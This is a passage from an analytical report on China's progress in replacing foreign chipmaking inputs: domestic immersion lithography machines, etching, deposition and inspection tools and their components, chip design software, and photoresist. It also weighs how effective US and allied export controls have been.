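A domestic machine would make China less dependent on new imports and foreign servicing. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build Chinese DUV machines, but its only sustained sales have been of old i-line machines, mostly for chip packaging. AI Futures Project reports that SMEE made a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold almost none since. As of mid-2026, there was little evidence of its planned 28 nm machine, the SSA800, beyond statements and rumours.

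SMEE claims that Chinese suppliers now provide over 90 percent of the key components in its front-end machines, which print circuits on wafers. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) also reports that the equipment is moving into volume production. But front-end machines include types several generations older than immersion, so the claim is weak evidence that SMEE has a working immersion machine.

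A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster. It belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that grew out of Huawei. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine in 2025. Most of the machine's components are Chinese but some come from abroad, according to *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025).

All About Industries describes the machine as modelled on ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008 and rated for "28-nanometer structures" in a single exposure. This must mean the 28 nm node, because no immersion machine can print lines that narrow in one exposure. The machine's makers hope to reach 7 nm, and possibly 5 nm, with multi-patterning. There are no reliable public figures for its speed or alignment error, which are needed to judge whether this is realistic.

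Fedasiuk and Torres give a 28 nm machine that SMIC is testing for 7 nm chips as an example of how imported tools escape the rules, but the news report they cite is about the Chinese-made Yuliangsheng machine. That machine is evidence of Chinese progress in lithography and doesn't show whether the rules let too many foreign machines through.

China began producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet machines in 2026. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters's source expected the machine to need more testing and thought it was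 far from matching ASML's.

Accounts differ on whether the first five machines have arrived. Reuters reported on 29 July that customers were still waiting for them, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported a day later that Aishengna had delivered them. Either way, fabs still have to find out whether the machines work on real wafers day after day. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that building a handful is little evidence of alignment, speed and reliability in volume production.

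Five machines, or even 25, are very few compared with ASML's output, but making AI dies does not require many. If each Chinese machine managed only 600,000 passes a year, a quarter of the ceiling for ASML's model, 14 of them could print 1.6 million AI dies a year at 20 percent yield and 80 passes per wafer. The number planned by the end of 2027 would be enough if the machines could align well enough for 7 nm work and their owners used most of them for that purpose. Neither looks likely by then. One of the three intended customers makes memory, and fabs will probably try the machines first on layers where mistakes do less damage.

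Forecasts of when Chinese immersion machines will matter commercially range from 2028 to 2038:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 | Machines in high-volume production | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project, from the history of the industry | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale commercial use | 2032–2038 |
| AI Futures Project, from the history of ASML's products | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale commercial use | 2033–2036 |

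Much of the disagreement comes from using different milestones. UBS's forecast, reported by TrendForce, is for building immersion machines in quantity, and a machine good enough for 28 nm chips could meet it. AI Futures Project's milestone is large-scale production of 7 nm chips, which took ASML and its customers years longer to reach.

AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026, a month before the news that production had begun. Yuliangsheng had been aiming for mass production in 2027 at the earliest, so the first machines came slightly ahead of schedule. If they are equivalent to the NXT:1950i, which AI Futures Project dates to 2009, China is about 17 years behind. ASML needed six more years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach 7 nm with its own machines between 2032 and 2035,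 only about a year earlier than the group's product-based estimate.

China could beat that pace for the same reasons as in EUV. In immersion, it has the further advantage that its fabs own hundreds of ASML machines, which engineers can study, and already know how to make 7 nm chips with them. The main obstacle is that the ASML machines are better, so a fab that can still buy and service them has little commercial reason to risk its wafers on a Chinese one. Nikkei quotes an executive who supplies major Chinese chipmakers as saying that most production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines.

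## Etching, deposition and inspection tools, and the parts inside them

Chinese fabs probably own enough immersion machines to print the AI processors that Huawei wanted in 2026, so other tools may limit output more. The three large American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, sell these tools, which are used for etching, deposition, ion implantation, cleaning and inspection. If the United States has its own chokepoint in chipmaking tools, it must be in one of these classes.

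### What the tools do

An advanced etching machine cuts with plasma. It pumps the air out of a chamber, lets in a gas that often contains fluorine or chlorine, and applies radio-frequency power, which turns the gas into plasma by stripping electrons from some of its molecules. An electric field then pulls the charged molecules straight down onto the wafer, so they cut steep walls instead of spreading sideways. The machine has to cut billions of features to the same depth and stop at the right layer.

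Deposition machines build films in several ways. In physical vapour deposition, ions usually knock atoms off a block of metal and the atoms settle on the wafer. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid behind. Atomic layer deposition splits that reaction into two steps. One gas sticks to the surface until the surface is covered, the machine flushes out the leftover gas, and a second gas reacts with the layer that stuck. Each cycle adds only about 0.1 nm, so the process is slow, but it coats vertical walls as evenly as flat surfaces.

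An ion implanter uses a magnet to pick out the right kind of ion before firing it into the silicon. Cleaning machines wash off particles and residue without damaging the pattern. Inspection tools look for defects, and metrology tools measure the pattern.

Multi-patterning makes a fab more dependent on etching and deposition. A layer printed in one exposure needs one etch to transfer its pattern. Self-aligned double patterning needs one deposition and four etching or removal steps, and quadruple patterning needs two depositions and six such steps, not counting any steps to cut the lines. The steps also have to be more precise, because the thickness of the deposited coating sets the width of the line. At a 32 nm pitch, lines are about 16 nm wide, so a coating 1 nm too thick makes them about 6 percent too wide. Fabs generally use atomic layer deposition for these coatings. A Chinese fab without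 EUV therefore needs better etching and deposition tools than it would with EUV, and American firms lead in both.

### How much China has replaced

Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm Bernstein, estimate in *China Semicap* that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 16 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025.

| Class | Main US suppliers | Main Japanese suppliers | Main Chinese suppliers | Chinese share of home market, 2025 |
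|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC | 31% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | 27% |
| Ion implantation (doping) | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Sumitomo Heavy Industries | Kingstone, Naura | 13% |
| Inspection and metrology | KLA, Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | Skyverse | 10% |
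| Cleaning | Lam Research | Screen, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research, Naura | Not given |

The China Semiconductor Industry Association puts the share higher, at 35 percent overall and above 40 percent in etching and deposition, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Bernstein's figure is a share of spending, so the share of machines would be higher if Chinese machines are cheaper. Bernstein's figure may also be too low because, as Lin and colleagues explain in a companion note, most Chinese toolmakers record a sale about a year after the order, and the import figures may include machines that fabs bought to stockpile.

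A rising share does not show which chips the tools can make. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes the gains mostly to older nodes. It reports that Naura supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. Bernstein's analysts, by contrast, think the increase before 2025 came mainly from advanced logic and flash memory, where fabs most urgently needed to replace foreign tools, and that older logic began to follow only in 2026.

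Naura, based in Beijing, is the largest Chinese toolmaker and has the broadest range of tools. It ranked fifth among toolmakers worldwide by sales in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026). TrendForce reported in February 2026 that Naura's etching tools for 28 nm chips are in mass production, and Chinese toolmakers are trying to reach 14 nm. Naura and AMEC together account for 95 percent of Chinese toolmakers' sales of dry etching tools, and each has about 15 percent of the home market.

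AMEC has the best evidence that its tools are used to make advanced chips. Gerald Yin, who had worked at Applied Materials and Lam Research, co-founded it in Shanghai in 2004. By June 2026 fabs had installed more than 8,800 of its process chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). TSMC's use of AMEC's etching tools at 7 nm is stronger evidence than sales to Chinese fabs, because TSMC had no political reason to choose a Chinese machine. Reports differ on whether TSMC also uses them in production at 5 nm or is still validating them.

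Piotech specialises in chemical vapour deposition. According to Catenaa's *China surpasses targets in domestic semiconductor equipment production*, its share of one plasma-assisted type doubled to 30 percent on a production line at the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The line makes 3D flash memory, which manufacturers classify by the number of stacked layers instead of by node. China has made much less progress in atomic layer deposition.

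SiCarrier, the Huawei-linked toolmaker whose subsidiary Yuliangsheng built an immersion machine, is harder to assess. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says that SiCarrier and three chip fabs belong to the same arm of the Shenzhen government. An earlier CSET study found that Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to spend years testing and refining their machines. Shared ownership may ease that problem for SiCarrier, but if its machines go mainly to fabs with the same owner, market data could miss some of its progress.

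Chinese fabs still buy American etching tools when they can. Lam's Chinese revenue rose 36 percent in 2025, while Tokyo Electron's fell 20 percent and Applied Materials' fell 12 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to new demand from advanced logic, where Lam is strong, and note that most dry etching tools are not banned. From 2018 to 2024, however, Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales grew by 25 percent a year, compared with 15 percent for Lam and 12 percent for Applied Materials. Bernstein attributes this to Chinese fabs caring more about avoiding American suppliers than about buying Chinese machines. An American restriction on etching or deposition tools therefore needs Japan's support. A restriction on deposition tools also needs Dutch support, because the Dutch company ASM International makes atomic layer deposition tools.

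Etching as a whole is no longer a strong candidate for a chokepoint, but some specialised tools may be. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026) singled out cryogenic etching machines, which chill the wafer to cut deep, narrow holes in flash memory. It also named the etching and deposition tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory. Congress later dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic machines.

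### Why inspection tools are harder to replace

Engineers can tune an etching machine by etching a wafer, measuring the result and adjusting the gas, power or temperature until it is right. A machine that is not good enough for the finest layer can still etch a coarser one. Inspection machines do the checking, so to find out what a new inspection machine has missed, a fab needs one it already trusts, usually from KLA.

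Searching a wafer for defects is also difficult. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 71,000 mm². A machine that examined it in squares 50 nm across would have to check 28 trillion of them, or nearly 8 billion a second to finish in an hour. If it wrongly flagged one good square in a billion, it would raise 28,000 false alarms on every wafer. An inspection machine therefore needs a stable light source, excellent optics, fast sensors and software that can distinguish harmful defects from harmless variations. KLA has spent decades refining that software with data from the world's leading fabs.

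KLA's Chinese revenue grew by 28 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, then fell slightly in 2025. Because Chinese competition was very limited, Lin and colleagues conclude that the decline came from fabs having bought some machines early. Yole Group also finds that China still depends on foreign vendors for high-end inspection and metrology.

A fab can process wafers without a new inspection machine, but it will take longer to find out why its chips fail. This delay matters most for large AI dies, which have low yields even in a well-run fab. The stockpiled KLA machines reduce the effect on existing production lines, so a restriction mainly hurts new lines and new processes.

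China is starting to catch up in inspection and metrology tools too. Chinese firms' sales of them grew 63 percent in 2025. If those sales kept growing at that rate in a market growing 15 percent a year, the Chinese share would reach about 28 percent in 2028, roughly the share Chinese firms had in deposition in 2025. The early gains would probably be in simpler machines, so the share could rise well before Chinese tools matched KLA's best.

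Inspection is the strongest American chokepoint among these classes, though the United States does not hold it alone. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, credits the five largest toolmakers with 100 percent of the market for inspection and metrology tools and for advanced etching and deposition tools. This is an exaggeration, because Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec sell advanced inspection machines and are not among the five, and neither is AMEC. Japan has controlled exports of some inspection tools since July 2023, as part of a list of 23 categories (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*).

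### The parts inside the machines

Toolmakers buy many of their parts from specialist suppliers. Restricting those parts could therefore hurt Chinese toolmakers even in etching, where China has made much progress in replacing finished foreign machines.

An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer in place during etching. It is a ceramic plate with electrodes inside, and applying a voltage to them pulls the wafer against the plate. Suction would not work in a vacuum, and clamps would cover part of the wafer. Helium behind the wafer carries heat into the plate. Hotter areas of the wafer etch at a different rate, so a chuck that cools the wafer unevenly lowers yield. Japanese ceramics specialists, including Shinko Electric and Kyocera, are among the leading suppliers.

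A radio-frequency generator powers the plasma, and an impedance matching network makes sure the power gets there. Most generators are designed to feed an electrical load of 50 ohms, but a plasma's resistance is different and changes during the process. If the plasma behaves like a simple resistance of Z ohms, the share of the power that bounces back is

reflected share = ((Z − 50) / (Z + 50))²

With a 5-ohm load, 67 percent of the generator's power would reflect back. The matching network limits this by adjusting its capacitors to keep the load on the generator close to 50 ohms. If it adjusts too slowly, the plasma flickers and the etch depth varies. The American companies MKS and Advanced Energy are leading makers of both generators and matching networks. Their competitors include Daihen in Japan and Comet in Switzerland.

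Pumps remove air and waste gases from the chamber, and valves control what flows in and out. The leading suppliers include the Swedish-owned British pump maker Edwards, Ebara of Japan, and the Swiss vacuum valve maker VAT. Inspection machines also need specialised lasers and optics.

Estimates of how much Chinese toolmakers depend on imported parts are vague. McGuire calls China "extremely reliant" on American and allied components but gives no figure. Industry sources in index.vn's *China’s imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia* say that nearly every component now has a Chinese version, though these are not yet as durable or reliable as foreign ones.

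Durability can matter more than expected because some parts operate many times per wafer. A machine that deposits a 16 nm coating at 0.1 nm per cycle opens each of its two gas valves 160 times per wafer. A copied valve that lasted a million openings might pass every early test, but a fab would have to replace it after 6,250 wafers.

### Whether restricting parts would work

In December 2024 the United States barred Naura, Piotech and other leading Chinese toolmakers from buying American-made components, according to TechNode's *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List* (2024). The United States also restricted other companies, including SiCarrier. McGuire testified that allied governments had not imposed similar restrictions, except on components specially designed for tools already under their countrywide export controls.

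McGuire considers this a significant loophole. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems for chipmaking tools, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing vendors. A Chinese company that loses its American supplier can therefore turn to a Japanese one. McGuire would extend American restrictions to parts from allied countries sold to Chinese toolmakers, and exempt countries that adopt equivalent rules. The House Select Committee also recommends restricting important components and regularly asking the industry which ones are critical.

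The main objection to restricting parts is that they are much harder to control than machines. Some valves would fit in a suitcase, so they are easier to divert than an etching machine. Makers of solar panels and display screens also use vacuum pumps, valves and radio-frequency generators, so an exporter may not know where a part sold to a distributor will end up. Restricted foreign parts have reportedly already ended up in China's EUV prototype. A countrywide ban would make the rule simpler but would also stop sales to solar and display makers.

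Smuggling enough parts for a whole industry would be much harder. AMEC alone has installed thousands of chambers, and an etching chamber needs a chuck, a generator, a matching network and pumps, some of which wear out. Bulk purchases through front companies would be difficult to hide. Chuck suppliers also usually build for a particular chamber, so they have a good idea who the final user is, whereas a standard pump could go almost anywhere. The objection is therefore strong for pumps and valves but fairly weak for chucks and inspection optics.

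The American restriction had no obvious effect on Chinese toolmakers' sales in its first year. Their revenue at home rose 49 percent in 2025, to $11 billion. Naura lost access to American parts in December 2024 and the restriction did not cover AMEC, yet each kept about the same share of Chinese sales of dry etching tools. This fits McGuire's view that allied suppliers filled the gap, but stockpiles or adequate Chinese parts could also explain it. Toolmakers record sales about a year after the order, so many machines counted in 2025 may contain parts bought before the restriction. Results for 2026 will be a better test, and Bernstein forecasts another 36 percent increase in revenue.

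Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official quoted by index.vn, warns that restrictions by the United States alone may be less effective because listed companies can find other suppliers. Japan's participation would matter most for chucks, but Swiss valves and British pumps would remain available unless those governments joined too. McGuire's argument suggests a problem even for a full coalition, because if toolmakers design their machines to accept parts from several vendors, they can also switch to a Chinese part once it is reliable enough.

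## Design software and photoresist

Unlike machines and their parts, design software does not wear out, and a customer with a working copy can keep running it and make more copies. But photoresist is used up on every wafer and generally spoils within about a year. The US halted most sales of design software to China for about five weeks in 2025, and Japan restricted photoresist exports to South Korea in 2019.

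### How design software ties users to three companies

EDA (chip design) software turns an idea for a chip into a layout that a fab can print. Engineers first use a hardware language such as Verilog to describe what the circuit should do, and a simulator predicts how it will behave. A synthesis program converts the description into a network of logic gates. Place-and-route software decides where each gate goes on the die and draws the wires between them. Before anyone makes masks, sign-off tools check whether signals arrive on time, whether the layout matches the intended circuit and whether every line and gap obeys the fab's rules. Kleinhans (2022), in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma*, counts more than 40 steps in all.

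Sign-off, the final check of a design before manufacturing, has to be almost perfect. On a chip with 20 billion transistors, a tool that missed one fault per billion transistors would leave 20 faults, and any of them could ruin every copy of the chip. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study of controls on this software (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025), cites a projected cost of $725 million to design a 2 nm chip. A company spending that much has little reason to save money by using an unproven checking program.

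Software companies must also adapt their tools to each fab's process design kit, and TSMC updates its kits about once a month. Kleinhans points out that fabs may prefer to do this work with three suppliers instead of thirty. High research costs and engineers' reluctance to learn new programs also keep the market concentrated. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics) are the only companies whose software covers every step for every type of chip. But designers often mix programs from several vendors, so a Chinese company can win business at one step without offering software for the others.

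### What Chinese software can do

Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier of design software (EDA), had about 6 percent of the Chinese market in 2024. It has compared replacing Synopsys and Cadence to "coming to carmakers and asking to build rockets". In 2022 it had a complete set of tools only for analogue chips and hoped to have one for the most advanced logic chips by 2030. Empyrean now claims its tools support designs down to 7 nm, and Huawei claims to have software for 14 nm and above. Chinese products covered about 70 percent of EDA tool categories in 2023, but nobody had combined them into a complete toolchain. Reinsch and Junusova judge that in 2025 Chinese tools were still far from replacing the full American range, especially for 5 and 3 nm designs.

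Chinese design software suppliers spend about $270 million a year on research, out of $4.6 billion worldwide, and employ about a tenth of the industry's specialists. They do better in specialized products. Kleinhans rates S2C as globally competitive in hardware for testing chip designs before production, and Primarius earned half of its 2021 revenue abroad.

Market shares are a poor guide to how fast China is catching up, because the published figures conflict. Reinsch and Junusova variously put the three leading suppliers' share in China at about 70 percent and 80 percent, down from 90 percent in 2021. They also give Chinese firms 11.5 percent in 2020 and 12.5 percent in 2022, which leaves no room for the three suppliers to have held 90 percent in 2021. The figures must come from different counts, so comparing them could make the American decline look faster than it was.

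China's fabs do not yet need design software for 3 nm. SMIC's newest process is only slightly denser than TSMC's refined 7 nm process, so software that works well at 7 nm would cover most of what Chinese fabs can make. In 2022 Kleinhans expected Chinese software companies to struggle below 14 nm because they would have to develop their tools with TSMC or Samsung, which Washington could easily stop. SMIC has since become a domestic partner at 7 nm. The forecast that no Chinese company would offer a full rival to the American tools this decade still looks reasonable, but China could do without one if it needs chips only from its own fabs.

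### The restrictions of 2022 and 2025

In August 2022 the United States restricted exports of software for designing gate-all-around transistors, acting with 41 other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel that the current flows through. In the older fin design it touches the channel on only three sides, which gives less control at very small sizes. The software companies complained that the rule was unclear and produced versions that didn't support the new transistors. Chinese customers who already had the full software could keep using it, but they lost updates and technical support.

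Kleinhans thought this restriction alone would probably be enough to hold back Chinese chip design, and that it would cost American firms little because China provided only about 15 percent of Cadence's and Synopsys's revenue. The restriction has not really been tested yet, because SMIC's newest process still uses fins, so a Chinese designer needs the restricted software only for chips that a foreign fab would make. It will matter more if a Chinese fab starts to develop gate-all-around transistors.

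The 2025 restriction was much broader. In late May, the Commerce Department sent letters to the three companies instead of publishing a rule. Cadence's letter required a licence to supply most types of EDA software and related technology if any party to the deal was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). The letter also covered Chinese military users anywhere. The letters seem to have surprised the industry. According to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*, the chief executive of Synopsys denied during an earnings call that the company had received one, and the company later withdrew its financial forecast.

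All three companies suspended sales and technical access in China (Caixin Global, 2025). The requirement applied to exports and transfers, so it did not itself forbid Chinese companies from running software they had already installed. They immediately lost access to new licences, updates and help from the suppliers' engineers.

The letters were part of a trade dispute. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes them as a US response to China halting rare earth exports earlier that month. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up approvals of rare earth exports and the United States agreed to withdraw its measures. Tom's Hardware reported that Synopsys received notice on 2 July, 34 days after its letter of 29 May, that the restriction had ended. Siemens, whose letter was dated 23 May, told China Daily that it had resumed sales and support (Ma and Zhong 2025, *US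 lifts chip design export curbs on China*).

The episode showed that Washington can stop sales of this software within days, without help from an ally. Five weeks was too short to show how well China could manage without the software, because chip design projects often take several years. Trivium China (2025) had judged the ban too disruptive to keep and thought it was a negotiating tactic. By lifting the ban, the United States regained some of the rare earth supply it had before the dispute, which left American firms and China's chip industry roughly where they had started.

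Reinsch and Junusova argue that using the software as a bargaining chip will push China to fund replacements faster. They had funding from the toolmaker Applied Materials and from an industry alliance that represents design-software companies, both of which benefit from looser restrictions. Their own figures show that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020, before either restriction, and then grew by only one percentage point by 2022. The earlier growth may still have been a response to American pressure, since the bans on ZTE and Huawei came in the same period.

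### How long old software stays useful

The sanctions on Huawei are a longer test than either restriction. They began to cut the company off from updates and support for American design software in 2019, but it had already bought many ten-year licences for software that worked down to 7 nm. Huawei has since designed the Kirin 9000S (2023) and the Kirin 9030 (2025), both for SMIC processes that did not exist when the sanctions began. It must have adapted its old software, used Chinese tools or obtained newer American ones through intermediaries. A teardown cannot show which, but six years of sanctions did not stop Huawei from designing chips as advanced as any that SMIC could make.

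Existing copies of the design software become less useful over time. If Huawei bought its licences just before the sanctions, they expire around 2029. Software that no longer gets updates also needs more and more workarounds as fabs add new materials and rules. This would most affect a company trying to design for a process quite unlike any its software supports.

Intermediaries and piracy weaken the restriction further. Reinsch and Junusova report that the Chinese weapons maker Norinco bought EDA software through Singapore and the British Virgin Islands, and that subsidiaries of a sanctioned defence electronics group bought it through distributors in Hong Kong. An industry committee estimates that 30 to 40 percent of EDA use worldwide relies on pirated licences. Reinsch and Junusova think large-scale piracy is impractical below 28 nm, because the fab's design kit changes often and checks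 for a valid licence. But this protection needs the fab's cooperation, and while TSMC would have reason to question a customer that uses pirated software, SMIC might help one.

### How photoresist works and why fabs rarely change it

Advanced photoresists are chemically amplified, meaning that a little light triggers many reactions. The main ingredient is a polymer (a long-chain molecule) whose side groups stop it dissolving in the developing liquid. A second ingredient releases acid where light hits it. The fab then bakes the wafer, and each acid molecule cuts off one side group after another, which makes the exposed areas soluble. A resist without this amplification would need a much longer exposure.

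The acid also spreads, which blurs the pattern. If it drifts 4 nm into each side of a 40 nm line, the line loses a fifth of its width. Chemists add a base to neutralise stray acid, but then the resist needs more light. *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls this the industry's triangle problem, in which improving any one of resolution, sensitivity and line-edge smoothness tends to worsen the other two.

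The problem is worse with EUV, because each particle of light, or photon, carries about 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nm. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 EUV photons arrive on each square nanometre, compared with about 290 at 193 nm. On a patch 5 nm across, the number of photons varies randomly by about 4 percent with EUV and 1 percent at 193 nm. Spots that get too little light by chance can become defects.

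Fabs also generally need photoresist with metal impurities at the parts-per-billion level or lower, because stray metal atoms can change how a transistor conducts.

A fab cannot simply buy another brand of the same grade. Memory and logic chips need different formulas, and different layers of one chip may too. Suppliers develop these formulas with each customer and test them on its production line. Huxiu credits the Japanese companies with thousands of formulas proven this way. CNA's *台積電磁吸效應 解密日本全球光阻劑大廠JSR來台戰略* (2026) reports that JSR, one of those companies, is expanding in Taiwan to develop materials with TSMC. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times says the yield of one Chinese resist plunged in testing because the resist did not suit the temperature of the lithography process.

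A fab also cannot stockpile enough resist to last until a replacement is ready. Most advanced resists keep for roughly six months to a year in cold storage, because their ingredients slowly react even in the dark. If a Chinese replacement took three years to qualify, a fab with a full year's stock would still face a two-year gap.

### Who makes each grade

Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, held 72.5 percent of the world photoresist market in 2021, according to The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi’s Taiwan remarks* (2026). Their position is stronger in advanced grades. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) puts Japan's share of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) resists at 95 percent. South Korea is the main alternative. Huxiu reports that Dongjin Semichem supplies argon-fluoride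 (ArF) resist to Samsung and that Korean EUV resists are one or two generations behind Japan's.

| Grade | Wavelength | Main use | Share of Chinese demand that Chinese firms supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | Older, simpler chips | Over 30% |
| Krypton fluoride (KrF) | 248 nm | Middle generations and coarser layers | Over 15% (2025) |
| Argon fluoride (ArF) | 193 nm | Dry and immersion DUV, including 7 nm chips | Under 1% |
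| EUV | 13.5 nm | The most advanced chips | None |

The figures for the first two grades come from Huxiu, and those for ArF and EUV come from a broker's research summarised in CFi.CN's *三井并购JSR加速光刻胶供应链重构 国产替代逻辑升维* (2026). Other estimates differ widely. The Taiwanese commentary *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (愛傳媒, 2026) puts the Chinese share above 60 percent for the oldest grades and below 5 percent for KrF.

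ArF is the most important grade now because every immersion machine uses it and China has no EUV machines in production. Among Chinese companies, Nata Opto-Electronic had sold six ArF products by the end of 2025, and Xuzhou B&C supplies SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. But Huxiu puts Nata's annual resist revenue at just over 20 million yuan, less than 0.5% of the Chinese market, which fits the low estimate for the grade as a whole.

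### What happened when Japan restricted South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans chips) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens). The dispute began with South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. From 4 July, exporters needed a licence for each contract instead of a bulk licence covering many shipments, according to WorldECR. Haggard and Kim stress that this was never an outright ban. Fear of a ban still led Korean companies to look for other suppliers.

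| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports, early 2019 | Japanese exports to South Korea after the controls | Change in Korean dependence after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | Fell steeply | Down 33 percentage points |
| Photoresist | 92% | No large fall | Down 6 points |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | No large fall | Still above 90% |

The import shares come from The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime history*, and the later changes come from Asia Business Daily.

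The Japan Times (2019) reported that hydrogen fluoride shipments fell by 83.7 percent in volume between June and July 2019. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compared trade after the controls with an estimate of trade without them, and found a 96.8 percent fall in hydrogen fluoride exports but no large fall in the other two materials. A version published a year earlier put the hydrogen fluoride fall at 87.9 percent, so the exact size varies with the method, but the contrast between the materials holds either way.

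South Korea replaced much of the missing hydrogen fluoride by buying more from the United States and Taiwan and by expanding domestic production. According to ETNews, Soulbrain doubled its planned output of high-purity liquid and SK Materials made the gas. Some of the new imports may have been Japanese hydrogen fluoride rerouted through other countries, a possibility Makioka and Zhang raise. Japanese exports to the United States rose by 94.6 percent while American exports to South Korea were also rising. Japan's total production did not fall, which is consistent with rerouting.

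Photoresist also came through a third country. Samsung reportedly bought up to ten months' supply of one type from a company in Belgium, according to DHL, and Korean imports of Belgian resist more than quadrupled. The supplier was widely believed to be a joint venture between JSR and the Belgian research centre imec. If so, Samsung's supplier was outside Japan but still depended on a Japanese company.

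The lasting effects followed the same pattern. Hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell from $5.29 million in June 2019 to $680,000 in May 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*. But imports of photoresist and polyimide from Japan rose in 2020 as Korean chipmaking boomed. Japan restored bulk licences for photoresist in late 2019, according to AnandTech's *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*, and lifted the remaining controls in 2023.

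Japan's restrictions on hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea backfired, but Japan supplied less than half of Korean imports, and other countries already made the chemical. The Japanese share was far higher for photoresist, but Japan kept approving shipments. The resist controls also covered only grades for wavelengths below 193 nm, which in practice meant EUV, not the widely used ArF grade. People often cite this case as proof that restricting materials backfires, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if Japan stopped selling ArF resist to a country with no other source.

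### Rumour and record on resist for China

Japan has not announced a ban on photoresist exports to China. Its 2023 controls covered 23 kinds of equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* lists the 2025 additions as processors, lithography machines and cooling systems for quantum computers.

Rumours of a ban have nevertheless spread at least twice. In late 2025, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, reports claimed that Japan had stopped shipments. Asia Business Daily ran the story as fact in *The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments*. Japan's chief cabinet secretary reportedly denied it on 3 December. In June 2026, an article on the Chinese site NetEase claimed that the four big Japanese makers had stopped taking orders for ArF and EUV resist. It put China's first-quarter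 imports from Japan at 111.3 tonnes, down 95 percent from a year earlier. Neither the Japanese government nor the companies had confirmed a halt when Asia Times covered the claim.

Chinese customs data do not support the rumour. Huxiu found that China imported over 8,900 tonnes of photoresist from Japan between January and May 2026, including about 5,100 tonnes in the first quarter. 愛傳媒 also finds no fall, but gives a total of 21,100 tonnes for the same five months, and the difference is unexplained. Both totals combine all grades, and monthly imports varied by more than 400 tonnes, so a halt in imports of a small grade such as ArF could go unnoticed. The data make the rumour's import figures implausible but do not prove that every kind of resist was still arriving.

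A milder claim is plausible but unconfirmed. 愛傳媒 writes that Japan moved ArF and EUV resist to case-by-case licensing in November 2025, with waits of up to 90 days, and CFi.CN's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026) repeats this from a broker. Neither cites a Japanese government document, and Huxiu maintains that Japan has never banned photoresist exports. But Japan already required licences for some resists in 2019, so officials could slow shipments without announcing anything new.

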